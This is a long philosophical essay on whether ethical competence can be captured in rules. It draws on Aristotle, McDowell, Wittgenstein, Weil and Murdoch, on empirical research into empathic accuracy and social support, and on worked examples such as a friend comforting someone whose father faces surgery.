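# Practical skill and judgement in ethics: what rules cannot capture

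## What it means to say that ethics cannot be written down as rules

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about how much of being good at ethics consists in knowing the right rules. Some build their theories around general principles, such as the utilitarian principle that an act is right if it maximises utility, roughly the total of well-being. Others follow a tradition that goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC. They hold that a good person sees what a situation calls for, and that nobody could write this ability down as rules. For example, the right words for helping someone in distress depend on tone and timing. John McDowell made the best-known modern argument for this view. Its defenders often use Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing facts about it.

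A rule here means a general statement, fixed in advance, of what to do in every case of a stated kind. Codifying ethics would mean putting what a competent person knows into a finite set of rules that someone without that competence could apply. Uncodifiability is the claim that nobody can do this for what a virtuous person knows.

The condition about who could apply the rules matters because a rule can have no exceptions and cover every case, yet be no help to anyone who doesn't already know what the right thing is. "Do the right thing" is such a rule. Chappell, in *Virtues and rules*, calls such rules formal, in contrast with substantive ones such as "Thou shalt not steal". Aristotle makes a similar complaint in Book VI about the advice to act as the right rule dictates. He thinks the advice is true but leaves its hearer no wiser, like telling a patient who asks which medicines to take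 "all those which the medical art prescribes".

### The parts of ethical competence

Suppose a woman with a walking stick gets on a crowded bus, and a man is sitting near the door. He has to look up from his phone and see that she is unsteady. He has to judge whether to offer his seat, since she may be getting off at the next stop or may hate being fussed over. He has to care enough to stand up even though his legs are tired. And he has to make the offer without drawing everyone's attention to her. He can fail at any one of these and do well at the other three.

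The psychologist James Rest divided moral action along the same lines in the 1980s, into sensitivity, judgement, motivation and implementation. In this report, ethical competence means all the abilities that let someone reliably do the right thing: noticing, judging, wanting and carrying it out. *Ethical competence in DNR decisions*, a study of Swedish doctors and nurses who decide whether to resuscitate cancer patients, reports that the literature contains no agreed definition. It cites one proposed list, drawn from eighteen articles: strength of character, ethical awareness, moral judgement and the will to do good. This list is close to Rest's, with strength of character roughly in place of implementation.

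A person must notice a consideration before they can weigh it. *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience* argues that noticing and judging are separate abilities, since a person may notice every relevant fact and then weigh the facts badly. Aristotle also distinguishes judging from acting on the judgement. What he calls understanding is only the ability to judge, and a person can exercise it on somebody else's affairs. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it, also directs what the person does.

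Writers on this subject tend to conflate context-sensitive judgement with practical skill. Context-sensitive judgement is the ability to work out what a particular situation requires, given the people involved and their history. Practical skill is the ability to do something well, which includes carrying out what one has already decided to do. A shy man may know exactly what apology he owes his sister and still deliver it badly. A practised salesman may be able to strike any tone he likes without knowing, or caring, which one he owes the customer. Aristotle calls the salesman's ability cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever aim one has set oneself, and thinks it praiseworthy only when the aim is noble. Showing that rules cannot fully capture good judgement therefore does not show that ethics is a skill. Nor would showing that ethics is a skill prove that rules cannot capture it, since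 many skills have good rules.

### Aristotle on conduct, law and craft

Aristotle argues in Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that generalisations about what is good hold only for the most part, since wealth has ruined some people and courage has ruined others. An educated person, he says, asks for as much exactness as the subject allows, and does not demand proofs from an orator or accept mere plausibility from a mathematician. In Book II he writes that particular cases allow even less exactness. They "do not fall under any art or precept", and the people acting must work out for themselves what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do.

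Aristotle's example is anger. Anyone can get angry, but it is hard to be angry with the right person, to the right extent, at the right time and for the right reason. It is also hard to say how far someone may stray from the right response before they deserve blame. At the end of Book II, Aristotle says that reasoning cannot settle that point and that "the decision rests with perception". In Book VI he compares this perception, which is distinct from senses such as eyesight and hearing, to seeing that the figure in front of one is a triangle. He adds that it takes years to acquire, which is why, in his opinion, young people can be brilliant mathematicians but do not have practical wisdom.

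Aristotle argues in *Book 5* that every law is general, and that on some matters no general statement is correct. The lawgiver therefore legislates for the usual case, knowing there will be exceptions. When one arises, the fair-minded person corrects the law as the lawgiver would have done if present. Aristotle calls this correction equity, and he attributes the need for it to the nature of human affairs, not to bad drafting. He likens the ruling that fits such a case to the leaden rule used by builders on the island of Lesbos, a measuring strip that, in the wording of *Of equity*, "adapts itself to the outline of each stone". The comparison leaves a place for rules, since the mason still measures with the strip, and equity corrects a law that still serves well enough in most cases.

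Practical wisdom also differs, for him, from craft (*techne*), the reasoned ability to make something. Chappell counts four differences in Book VI:

- A craft aims at some particular good, such as health or a sound bridle. Practical wisdom aims at living well overall.
- A craft has a product beyond the activity, whereas good action is its own end.
- One can practise a craft well or badly, but "excellent practical wisdom" says the same thing twice.
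- In a craft the deliberate mistake is the better one. A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose is a better pianist than one who can't help it, while a man who cheats a friend on purpose is worse than one who does so by accident.

A well-made chair is good whatever its maker was thinking, but Aristotle says in Book II that an act is justly done only if the person knows what they are doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character.

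Many commentators take Aristotle's four differences between virtue and craft as examples of a thorough unlikeness. Chappell thinks they are the only important differences, and doubts even the one about products, since flute-playing leaves no product and a judge produces verdicts. The disagreement matters for rules because crafts are full of them. A bridle-maker has to respect the breaking strain of leather and the shape of the horse's mouth, and someone who ignored such constraints entirely would not be making bridles. These rules exist for the sake of the craft. If virtue resembles craft in everything except the four differences, it probably has rules that serve it in the same way, and Aristotle's contrast is no evidence that good people do without them.

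### Four readings of "cannot be written down"

Someone who denies that ethics can be written down may be making any of four claims:

- (a) Every rule has exceptions.
- (b) No finite set of rules covers all cases.
- (c) Nobody can apply rules without judgement that is not itself a rule.
- (d) A complete description would still not give its reader the ability.

Exceptions are the most familiar of these. "Do not lie" is a good rule, but most people would readily break it to keep a friend's surprise party secret. Aristotle does not think that every rule has such exceptions. He says that adultery, theft and murder are always wrong, and that adultery is not made right by choosing the right woman or the right time. This may be true of murder only by definition, since "murder" already means wrongful killing and the rule leaves open which killings are murders. That objection is weaker against a rule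 prohibiting torture, which Chappell suggests may be absolute. So claim (a) is probably false if it means every rule.

Even if every short moral rule had exceptions, that would do little to show that ethics cannot be written down as rules, because a longer rule could include them. For example, the rule that years divisible by four are leap years has exceptions, but one sentence can cover them all: years divisible by four are leap years, except century years not divisible by 400. Aristotle makes a similar point about any single awkward case in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he says the lawgiver would have put it into the law if he had known about it.

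Claim (b) is that the awkward cases never run out. Suppose parents leave a babysitter two pages of sensible instructions, and that evening a neighbour comes to the door with the family's dog, which a car has hit. The instructions don't cover this, and another page would still have left other situations uncovered. Aristotle also seems to hold a version of this claim, since he thinks that on some matters no one can lay down a law and a city needs a separate decree for the occasion. A list of rules can be endless even when none of the rules has exceptions. A sport might ban drugs by name and allow no exemptions. Each ban is absolute and a laboratory can check it, but the list is never complete because chemists keep making new drugs.

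Recipes illustrate (c). "Knead until the dough is smooth and elastic" is sound advice for every loaf, but the cook still has to judge whether this dough is elastic yet. A cookbook writer can explain "elastic", but the cook must then judge whether the dough fits the explanation, and the same is true of any further explanation. Aristotle gives a similar example, in which a man who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than a man who knows only that chicken is wholesome.

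However, his example also supports the other side, since most cooks would need only one more fact, that chicken is light. And some of the judgement that rules leave to us is judgement everybody has. "Pick the strawberries that are ripe" covers every strawberry, and although applying it takes judgement rather than a further rule, a visitor to the farm can follow it after one reading. If the regress of rules for applying rules works against every rule, including the one about leap years, it shows nothing specific to ethics. Claim (c) is a problem for codification only where applying the rules takes judgement that an untrained person lacks. The regress alone doesn't show whether judging what is kind or fair is more like judging ripeness or more like a master baker's feel for dough.

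A touch-typing chart illustrates (d). It assigns every key to a finger, without exceptions, and a machine could follow it, but a beginner who has memorised it still hunts for the letters. Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre. He mocks those who take refuge in theory instead, comparing them to patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then do nothing they were told. A description can fall short because someone lacks the will to follow it, like these patients, or because they lack the training, like the beginner at the keyboard.

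These examples also show that the four claims are independent. The short leap-year rule has exceptions, but its full version is complete, a pocket calculator can apply it, and anyone who reads it can use it. The drug list is never finished, but its entries have no exceptions and chemical tests settle whether they apply. The strawberry rule takes judgement by eye to apply, but none of the other claims is true of it. Only (d) is true of the typing chart, since reading it does not make someone a typist. So evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. The claims also differ in whether they rule out codification. Claim (b) rules it out directly. Claim (c) rules it out where few people have the necessary judgement, and in those cases (d) tends to be true as well, since readers who lack the judgement won't get it from the page. On their own, (a) and (d) are compatible with a finished rulebook.

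### Deciding what to do and saying what was right

"Sell your shares on the day the price peaks" is a perfect test of whether an investor sold at the right time, but it is useless as advice because nobody can tell on the day that the price has peaked. Moral rules can also serve as tests or as advice. Chappell calls a rule deliberative if it explains how a person decided, and justificatory if it explains why the person was right. Chappell matches these to the distinction other philosophers draw between a decision procedure and a criterion, or standard, of rightness. One rule may do both, as when someone keeps a promise because it is a promise and is right to do so for that reason.

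Ethical theories differ on how closely the way a person decides must match the standard for judging the act. Act-consequentialists judge each act by its results but accept any way of deciding that produces good results, including not thinking about results at all. A very strict Kantian would want the two to match, so that a right act is one the person chose by consciously applying the correct principle. Chappell doubts that anyone really holds this extreme view and thinks that how closely the two match varies from virtue to virtue. It nearly always makes sense to ask oneself "What is the just thing to do here?", but asking "What is the self-forgetful thing to do here?" defeats its own purpose, even though an observer could say afterwards who had been self-forgetful.

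A standard of right action can therefore exist even if people cannot decide what to do by following rules. A utilitarian can grant that no set of instructions could have guided the man on the bus and still use the principle of utility to judge what he did. Leibowitz, in *Particularism in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, points out that native speakers can often tell that a sentence is grammatical without knowing why, and suggests that Aristotle's well-brought-up students recognise right acts in the same way. Speakers do this without consulting a grammar, whether or not a linguist could write one.

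It is unclear whether Aristotle believed in an exact standard of right action. Leibowitz notes that defenders of utilitarianism never answer a counterexample by saying that their principle is true for the most part, whereas Aristotle is content with principles of that kind. Leibowitz concludes that Aristotle meant to explain why right acts are right without any exceptionless principle. Others read Aristotle as holding that an act is right if and only if a fully virtuous person might do it in the circumstances. Leibowitz objects that this reverses the explanation, since a virtuous person chooses the act because it is right. This is a good objection to the standard as an explanation, but the standard might still correctly identify which acts are right. Terence Irwin argues that Aristotle was not a particularist, meaning someone who holds that sound moral judgement does not depend on a supply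 of moral principles. Leibowitz sets that argument aside because Irwin defines the dispute differently. Aristotle's text does not settle the matter, and a modern defender of uncodifiability needs arguments that do not depend on him.

People who hold that ethics is uncodifiable can still accept that every reason to act amounts to a rule of some sort. Chappell argues for this on the grounds that if certain circumstances give one person a reason to act, exactly similar circumstances give an exactly similar person the same reason. But such a rule may be as long as a full description of the situation, too long to consult when deciding what to do, and a rulebook made of such rules might never end. Uncodifiability is the claim that no finite set of rules would be enough to guide someone who lacks ethical competence, which is consistent with Chappell's argument.

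## Helping someone in distress: the example and the argument

Suppose four friends are eating in a pub when Ben's phone rings. His father has been in hospital for a week. Ben takes the call outside, comes back after five minutes and picks up the menu. Anna, who has known him since school, asks if he's all right, and he says "I'm fine" in a flat voice.

Anna could ask again, put a hand on his arm or leave him alone, and any of these could help or hurt. If Ben is usually talkative, the flat voice suggests bad news, but if he has been up since four he may just be tired. If he looks at her as he says it, he may want her to ask again. If he is holding the menu in front of his face, a second question will probably make him feel cornered, especially if one of the others at the table is his manager. A hand on his arm might steady him or bring on the tears he is trying to hold back until he gets home.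 Silence might be a relief, but it will probably hurt if Anna also kept quiet when his marriage ended last year and he told her months later that he had thought she didn't care.

Anna decides to ask the other two about their holiday, so that nobody is looking at Ben. On the walk to the station she asks how his father is, and he says the doctors want to operate. She starts telling him that surgeons do this operation every day, notices that he has begun to walk faster, and stops. After a while he says he hasn't told his mother yet. Anna asks whether he would like company when he does. She could not have planned that question in the pub, because it depended on something he had only just said. If he had slowed down and asked how she knew about the operation, she would have done better to keep talking about the surgeons.

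### The argument in premises

The argument that philosophers draw from cases like this runs roughly as follows:

1. What helps a person in distress depends on how that person is taking the exchange.
2. A helper finds this out largely from bodily and situational cues, such as tone, posture, timing, company and shared history.
3. What any one cue shows depends on the other cues.
4. No general rule that a helper could use in the moment covers all the combinations.
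5. So the competence of someone who reliably helps includes something besides knowing rules.

The first three premises are empirical, and psychologists have tested versions of them. Premise 4 is mostly philosophical because it concerns what a rule could do, but it also depends on how much people can remember and work out during a conversation. The conclusion is weaker than the claim that ethics is uncodifiable. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think a long enough book, read at leisure the next day, would explain what Anna should have done.

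The sheer number of combinations doesn't establish premise 4. Five cues that can each take three values give 243 combinations, and nobody could memorise a table that long. But a short rule can cover them all without listing them: score each cue from 0 to 2, add up the scores, and ask again if the total is six or more. A rule like this works only if each cue counts in the same direction whatever the others are, and premise 3 denies that. A smile usually suggests that someone is all right, but on a man describing his father's operation it may suggest the opposite. So the case against short rules rests on how the cues interact, and even then some cleverer short rule might work. (Whether moral reasons interact in the same way, as well as evidence about people's feelings, is a separate dispute.)

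The best short rule is probably "ask them what they need", since they know the answer. The psychologist Carl Rogers made "frequently checking with the person" part of empathy, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy*. But Anna did ask, and Ben said he was fine. A better rule would be to ask again later, in private. This would have worked with Ben, and I suspect it would help most people's friends. It still doesn't cover how long to wait, or that walking faster means she should stop talking.

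Premise 4 would be little threat to rules if any adult could fill in those gaps, so it matters how well people read each other.

### How well people read one another

The psychologist William Ickes devised a way to measure this ability, which he calls empathic accuracy. Researchers film two people talking, for instance in a waiting room. Each person then watches the recording, writes down their own thoughts and feelings at various moments, and guesses the other person's. Independent raters score how closely the guesses match the reports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people score only about 25 to 35 per cent. Reading people therefore seems harder than judging strawberries, but Anna's task is easier than the one Ickes set, because she doesn't need to know exactly what Ben is thinking, only whether he wants her to go on.

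Words matter more than premise 2 suggests. In *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, Hall and Schmid Mast (2007) filmed pairs of students arguing about which films of the past ten years had been most influential. They then asked 197 other students to guess what six of the speakers had been thinking or feeling, in sixteen excerpts of about half a minute each. Each student got the full video, only the sound, a transcript or a silent video. On average they scored 6.87 points out of 32. The words contributed most to accuracy, followed by tone of voice. Visual cues contributed least, though they still helped.

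This result counts against the view that we tell what someone is thinking or feeling mainly from posture and expression. But people arguing about films say much of what they think, while Ben's "I'm fine" reveals very little, so the experiment doesn't show which cues matter when someone is hiding distress.

Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to Ben's situation in *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm*. Their participants were 101 Swedish professionals, 34 of them with training as therapists. In one test, they matched clips of actors, a second or two long, to one of twelve emotion words. In the other, they watched or listened to people describing something bad that had happened to them, and guessed the speakers' unspoken thoughts and feelings. All the speakers smiled at times. Participants' scores on the first test,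 together with their profession, barely predicted how well they did on the second. The only sign of a connection was weak and appeared when participants judged feelings from sound alone.

Matching a smile to the word "happy" is close to following a rule, and it seems to be a different ability from understanding why someone smiles while describing a bad day. This gives premise 3 modest support, since each participant judged only four narrators and a rough measure can miss a real connection. An earlier meta-analysis that Flykt and colleagues cite did find a small connection, with scores on one kind of test explaining about 7 per cent of the variation in the other.

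A helper's skill also varies with the person they are helping, because the same cues can be harder to read in some people than in others. In *Do you feel me?*, a study of autism and empathic accuracy, participants read sadness and happiness less accurately in autistic narrators than in non-autistic ones, with no such difference found for anger or fear. *It Takes Two* reports that people who tend to share others' emotions read them more accurately than anyone else only when the other person is expressive.

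Shared history is less of an advantage than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that empathic accuracy tends to decline in long marriages. Anna has known Ben since school, so she knows what his silences used to mean, but she may also be too sure that she knows what this one means. People can also sometimes read others correctly without being sensitive to them as individuals. Critics of a 1940s empathy test pointed out that people could score well by holding accurate stereotypes. Someone who knew that Harvard graduates tend to be confident could guess how a particular graduate would rate himself. Such general knowledge can be written down, so even a good reader of people may owe part of their success to rules.

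If Ben had telephoned instead, Anna might have done just as well. Kraus (2017), in *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy*, even argued from five experiments that people read emotions better when they only hear the speaker. In one experiment, pairs of strangers talked about films and food, once in a lit room and once in the dark. But the advantage depends on how one measures accuracy. When Kraus compared the overall pattern of each listener's ratings with the speaker's own, people who only heard the speaker did significantly better in just two of the five experiments, although their average was higher in all five. *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions* (2018) reanalysed the data and found the advantage too small to matter in practice. The safer conclusion is that seeing the speaker added little in these experiments.

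### When support helps

Reading someone correctly is useful only if it leads to better help. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) asked couples to keep daily diaries while one partner prepared for a bar exam. One partner recorded giving many supportive acts that the other did not record receiving. This unnoticed support was the kind associated with better adjustment to the stress. Bolger and colleagues suggest that knowing they are being helped can upset people, perhaps because it makes them feel indebted or incapable. Anna's question about the holiday is an example of unnoticed help.

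"Help people without letting them notice" is probably too simple a rule, because whether the help fits the recipient seems to matter more than whether the recipient notices it. In a similar diary study of 67 couples who lived together, Maisel and Gable (2009) found that noticed and unnoticed support both did good, but only when the support was responsive, meaning roughly that it met the partner's needs and showed understanding. On days when it was, recipients were less sad and anxious and felt better about the relationship.

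These findings support premise 1, with the usual caution about diaries. A partner may help more openly on days that are already going badly, which would make open help look worse than it is. The findings also show that the rule "Help without being noticed" is specific but fails in some cases. "Be responsive" held up throughout Maisel and Gable's study, but it is close to a formal rule in Chappell's sense, and Anna can't work out from it what would fit Ben's needs.

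### Ruth and Sam

A person with good principles and intentions can still do serious harm in a conversation like Anna's. Adam Morton (2006), in *Moral Incompetence*, gives the example of Ruth, a professor who has just chaired an oral exam for Sam, a graduate student. The examiners pass him with some hesitation, but they agree that he isn't suited to research and should consider leaving. Ruth tells Sam in her office that he has passed, and then that most of the examiners think he doesn't have what it takes. When she sees his distress, she assures him that the department will write him strong letters for law school. Then she remembers she has a class to teach and offers him an appointment the following week. Sam had no idea that anyone doubted him. He falls into a dangerous depression and considers suicide, until another professor gets him to the university health service.

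Morton asks us to assume that Sam needed to hear the truth and that Ruth had a duty to tell him as kindly as possible. He also asks us to suppose that the kindness Ruth intends never comes across, and that she doesn't know this because she is too confident in her intentions to pay much attention to the results.

Ruth might be failing to discern what Sam needs, or she might discern it but fail to act on it well. Offering law school letters to a man whose plans have just collapsed looks like a failure to discern, because she sees that he is upset but not how badly. But she could also see exactly how badly he is taking it, decide to slow down, and still sound brisk. Practice at controlling her voice would help her then, but not if she thinks Sam is taking it well.

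Morton himself thinks Ruth also fails in self-knowledge, because she doesn't realise that what she is attempting needs more delicacy than she has. If she had known this, she could have asked colleagues who knew Sam how vulnerable he was, or begun with a long talk about his plans. People who are bad at being tactful can still act well by planning around that weakness.

Ruth's repeated failures are a good reason to think that she was not just unlucky. If she had failed only once, bad luck would be a reasonable explanation, and Morton says that most of us would hesitate to condemn her for it. In an earlier draft of the chapter, Morton simply stipulates that her failure "was not simply bad luck" and that the job was too hard for her, which is a weaker reason than the repeated pattern. Luck affects how much harm her fault does on a particular afternoon. A tougher student might have shrugged off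 the news, but Ruth would still have had the same fault.

It is harder to show that her failing is more than social. Morton calls it moral mainly because we would wish Ruth to be different for the same reasons we wish people were kinder or fairer. He adds that she may do more damage than someone who is slightly unkind. He also thinks her trouble may be specific to moral situations. It appears when she has to balance a person's interests against her duty to an institution, and she may be no worse than average at predicting people's reactions elsewhere. Morton compares her to people with good balance and coordination who never manage to ride a unicycle because they can't combine the two in the right way. But he concedes that in most real cases it is almost impossible to tell how specifically moral such a difficulty is.

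The appeal to what we would wish doesn't by itself distinguish moral faults from other faults. We might wish for the same reasons that a forgetful doctor had a better memory, but a bad memory is not a moral fault. Ruth is more like a driver with poor eyesight. Poor eyesight isn't a moral fault either, but driving without ever having had one's eyes tested is. On this view, Ruth's clumsiness is a social failing, and her failure to find out about it before taking on delicate conversations is a moral one. Morton's text fits this reading, since he says we would wish that she "took better stock of her actual social skills".

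A critic could object that Ruth is therefore overconfident, which is an ordinary vice, and that she lacked one of the standard virtues all along. Morton replies that we want to take her aside and tell her something about herself, rather than condemn her as we would a coward or wish she had different aims. He calls the ability to recognise the limits of one's virtues a meta-virtue, and doesn't think it matters much whether we count it as a virtue. It doesn't matter much for the argument about rules either, because Ruth has the right principles and means well, and these are not enough.

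A rule such as "Find out what the student expects before giving bad news, and never give it just before a class" would probably have prevented most of the harm, so her case does not show that rules are useless. The rule would be good for other people too, since the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that people in general are poor judges of how well they read others. How much trained helpers can gain from written guidance of this kind is an empirical question.

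### Attention and care

Several philosophers have tried to describe what Ruth lacks. The French philosopher Simone Weil thought that loving one's neighbour comes down to being able to ask, "What are you going through?" She thought this required attention, which means setting aside one's own thoughts to take in the other person. When Anna starts talking about surgeons, she may be reassuring herself as much as Ben, and she begins attending to him again when she notices his pace. Ruth thinks first about her duty to tell the truth, then about the letters, and then about her class.

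Iris Murdoch took the idea of attention from Weil and described it in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) as a "just and loving gaze". In her best-known example, a mother-in-law thinks her son's wife is common and noisy. She suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, looks again, and comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and fresh. She has been polite throughout, so the moral improvement is in how she sees her daughter-in-law. If Anna privately thought of Ben as someone who makes a fuss, she might hear his flat voice as a bid for sympathy. Murdoch would want her to question that view of him before she decided what to say. John McDowell sees virtue as a sensitivity to what situations require, and *An Ethics of Attention*, a thesis defending Weil, traces his view back through Murdoch to Weil.

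However, close attention is not always good. A blackmailer may study someone's distress more carefully than any friend would. Panizza acknowledges in *The Ethics of Attention* that some ordinary ways of attending are vicious and others morally neutral. This is why Murdoch's qualifier "just and loving" matters, and why attention cannot explain goodness by itself, since it has to be of a good kind.

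Lawrence Blum describes a case similar to Ruth's in *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1994). Theresa runs a department, and Julio, who works for her, has a painful leg condition. She accepts that the company must accommodate him, but she keeps offering him less than he needs because she doesn't grasp what the pain is like for him. Blum argues that knowing a principle does not tell a person when a situation calls for it, or how much it requires. He also doubts that moral perception is a single ability, since someone may be quick to notice physical discomfort but slow to notice an insult. So even if Anna is good with grieving friends, we can't assume she would have noticed Julio's pain.

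Care ethicists focus on the relationship more than on the helper's character. In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings argues that the person who cares is absorbed in the other's situation and moved to act on the other's behalf, and that caring is complete only when the other receives it. Anna's offer to go with Ben to see his mother would therefore be complete only if he received it as care. This describes a caring relationship well, but it is a harsh standard for judging helpers, because Ben might be inconsolable that night even if Anna did nothing wrong.

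Nurses seem to talk about comfort in much the same way. Benner (1997), in *A Dialogue Between Virtue Ethics and Care Ethics*, draws on a study of 130 critical care nurses in eight hospitals. The nurses often described "comfort measures" such as holding a hand or bringing a warm blanket, but they almost never claimed to have comforted anyone, because that depended on how the patient responded. One nurse described a baby on a ventilator who did worse the more the staff did to him. The staff began leaving him alone, laid him on his stomach and started feeding him, which they didn't ordinarily do with ventilated babies. Within two weeks he was off the ventilator.

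Benner concludes that nobody can ever adequately turn such skills into procedures, because nurses learn them by experience in particular relationships. This doesn't follow, since people learn their first language in the same way and linguists can still write down much of its grammar. Her evidence better supports the narrower claim that comfort depends on timing, trust and the patient's response, though it consists of nurses' own accounts of their work.

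Benner also says that some things in a situation simply stand out to experienced nurses as important, and that the nurses' emotions help direct them to these things. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a kind of perception. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, discuss the view that a virtuous person is perceptually attuned to whatever makes a moral difference. Toribio (2024) notes that this attunement could be understood as an ability to pick out patterns by their moral significance. A virtuous person might instead see and hear just what everyone else does, and differ only in what they attend to.

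In *Attunement and Reason*, a recent paper in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Wu argues that many claims about moral perception are really claims about attention. Wu defines attunement as a readiness to attend to something, and argues that people can act on a reason only if they attend to it. This account fits Ruth. She sees and hears well enough to notice that Sam is upset, but when she is carrying out an official duty, she isn't ready to treat his distress as a reason to change course.

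Wu compares practically wise people to doctors, who quickly get a sense of whether a patient is ill because their knowledge of health and disease directs their attention. Much of a doctor's knowledge comes from textbooks. If the comparison holds, general statements can help train a person's attention, even if nobody consults them while talking to a friend on the way to the station.

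## The argument that no set of rules captures what a kind person knows

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that nobody could write down everything a kind person knows, even with the time that Anna lacked on her walk to the station. He says that moral theorists often work from the outside in, first settling which acts are right and then describing virtue as a disposition to do them. McDowell works from the inside out, starting with what a virtuous person is like. He thinks we can grasp what right conduct is only by understanding how that person sees things.

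### Kindness as a sensitivity

Kind people reliably act kindly when the situation requires it. A lioness reliably defends her cubs, but McDowell thinks we call her courageous only by courtesy, because she acts from instinct. A kind person's reason for acting is that the situation calls for the act, so they must be aware that it does. They need only see the act as "the thing to do", without thinking of it as kind. McDowell concludes that a kind person is sensitive to a certain sort of requirement, and because this sensitivity is reliable, he counts what they learn through it as knowledge.

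He then argues that this sensitivity is the whole of kindness. If a man visits his sick neighbour only to gain a good reputation, his visit doesn't show kindness. For a kind man, the neighbour's need for company is the complete reason for the visit. A virtue is whatever explains virtuous acts. Since this sensitivity explains kind acts without any extra motive, it is the virtue of kindness.

One objection is that two people can see the same need and only one of them gets up from the sofa to help. McDowell, following Aristotle, answers that the one who stays doesn't see the need quite as the kind person does, because his wish to stay clouds his view of it. For a fully virtuous person, the neighbour's need silences the comfort of the sofa, meaning that the comfort doesn't count as a reason at all in that situation, rather than being outweighed. McDowell uses this idea to distinguish virtue from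 self-control, in which a person does the right thing against their own inclination. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that without silencing we have good reason to doubt that there is a clear line between the two. Many people would give up the clear line, since a man who visits his neighbour while wishing he were watching the football still seems kind. McDowell's case against rules doesn't depend on silencing, because someone who weighs reasons may be just as unable to write down how they do it.

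The case against rules relies more on McDowell's claim that the virtues form a single ability. Suppose a swimming coach has one place left on her team. Kate will be heartbroken if she misses out, but Joan won the trial and has a right to the place. A coach who noticed only feelings would wrongly choose Kate. McDowell assumes that a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct, so a truly kind coach must also notice Joan's right and see that it matters more here than Kate's disappointment. But fairness consists in noticing people's rights and giving them due importance, so kindness requires fairness. Any virtue can bear on the same situation as any other, so nobody can fully possess one without possessing them all. On this view, "kindness" and "fairness" name different exercises of one complex sensitivity.

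If McDowell is right about this, a code for kindness would have to be a code for the whole of ethics. Someone might write a short list of rules about other people's feelings, but it would also have to cover when feelings give way to rights, safety and honesty. His assumption that virtues never lead anyone astray is open to doubt, though. We say that people are kind to a fault, and we could describe a coach who picks Kate as kind but unfair. Blum's point that a person may notice physical discomfort quickly and insults slowly also suggests several abilities rather than one. McDowell can reply that he is describing complete virtue, which few people have. But the unfair coach lacks ethical competence whatever we call her, so anyone who wants to codify that competence has to deal with conflicts like hers.

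### The missing premise

If virtue is knowledge, we should be able to ask what a virtuous person knows. One traditional answer uses the practical syllogism, an argument that explains an action in the way that premises support a conclusion. The coach's might go like this:

- Major premise: the last place on a team should go to whoever wins the trial.
- Minor premise: Joan won the trial.
- Conclusion: the place should go to Joan.

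The coach knows the major premise before anyone gets into the water, and any spectator can supply the minor premise. The conclusion then follows by logic, so she doesn't need any special sensitivity. But this works in general only if someone can state a virtuous person's whole outlook in major premises. McDowell thinks that "to an unprejudiced eye" this should seem quite implausible. He says that someone who writes a code, however subtle and thoughtful they are, will eventually meet a case where applying it mechanically seems wrong to them. Even if they haven't changed their mind, they discover that the code never fully captured what they thought.

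For example, at the next trial Kate is leading when she stops to help a swimmer with cramp, and Joan wins. The coach gives Kate the place and adds an exception to her rule. At the trial after that, a girl stops to help someone when she is already half a length behind. The coach doesn't think this girl should get the place, so she has to add an exception to the exception.

This brief argument is McDowell's only direct one for uncodifiability. It amounts to a prediction that new awkward cases will always arise, which is claim (b) from the first section. The long history of amendments to laws and professional codes gives it some support. But two amendments don't show that another will always be needed. The coach could replace her patched rule with "The place goes to whoever would have won if nobody had needed help", which covers both cases.

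The argument also relies on how cases seem to the person who wrote the code. A utilitarian could agree that no code fits the coach's outlook and reply that her outlook is mistaken wherever it departs from the principle of utility. McDowell's conclusion would then be true of what the coach believes, but not of what is right. He has to answer that her verdicts are knowledge, which many readers will doubt because she can't state a principle behind them. McDowell thinks this doubt comes from a prejudice about rationality, and he spends much of the paper trying to remove it.

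### Adding two

The prejudice is that people act rationally only if they follow a universal principle that someone could formulate. Rationality does require consistency, so the coach must in some sense do the same thing at each trial. Someone with the prejudice will conclude that the coach is guessing or playing favourites unless she can say what that thing is. McDowell replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), in which everybody can state the rule.

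A teacher asks a pupil to start at 2 and keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and carries on correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil is baffled, because he thinks he is going on in the same way. All along, he has understood "add 2" as we would understand "add 2 up to 1000, and 4 after that".

Everything the pupil wrote before 1000 fits the odd rule as well as the ordinary one. It therefore doesn't show that his understanding of "add 2" was a mental mechanism that would produce the right number every time unless it broke down. If he had said "I'm adding 2 each time", that would have fitted both rules too, since he uses the same words for the odd one. A second rule explaining how to follow the first wouldn't help, because he could understand that one oddly as well. He couldn't have settled the matter by looking into his own mind either,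 since he would have sworn in advance that he would go on correctly.

McDowell accepts that we are right to be confident that people will write 1002 after 1000. He argues only that the mental clockwork does nothing to justify our confidence, because the evidence for the clockwork is the same behaviour that made us confident in the first place. He allows that a scientist might find a mechanism in the brain that explains what people write. But we also expect that writing 1002 will seem to them like going on as before, rather than like a habit that has taken over their hand, and he thinks imagining mental clockwork adds nothing to that expectation either.

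McDowell thinks our confidence rests on people responding to things in similar ways. He quotes the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, who lists what we share, including a sense of humour and a sense of what is outrageous, what is similar to what else, and what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. Cavell calls all this the "whirl of organism" and finds it terrifying that nothing firmer keeps our responses alike. McDowell compares this terror to vertigo and calls the idea that rules hold us on rails a "consoling myth".

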